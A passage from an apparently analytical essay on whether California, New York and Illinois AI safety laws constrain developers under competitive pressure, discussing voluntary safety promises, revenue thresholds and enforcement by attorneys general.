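The other reading is that the laws matter most for the least careful developer, and for every developer when competition tightens. Amodei's essay warned that companies could cut costs by removing classifiers, putting those that kept them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's February decision shows that even a company known for caution will abandon a burdensome promise when it fears falling behind. The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently doubted that separate voluntary promises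 were enough. In September they asked developers to negotiate a joint safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The second reading is right about the danger but gives these laws too much credit. A careless developer can comply by following a weak framework, and a smaller one needs no framework, because California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while narrowing the bill. Neither law requires the expensive kinds of restraint that competition most discourages, such as delaying a profitable model. The laws are more useful against a large developer that has made a specific promise and wants to break it quietly, if somebody finds out and the attorney general acts.
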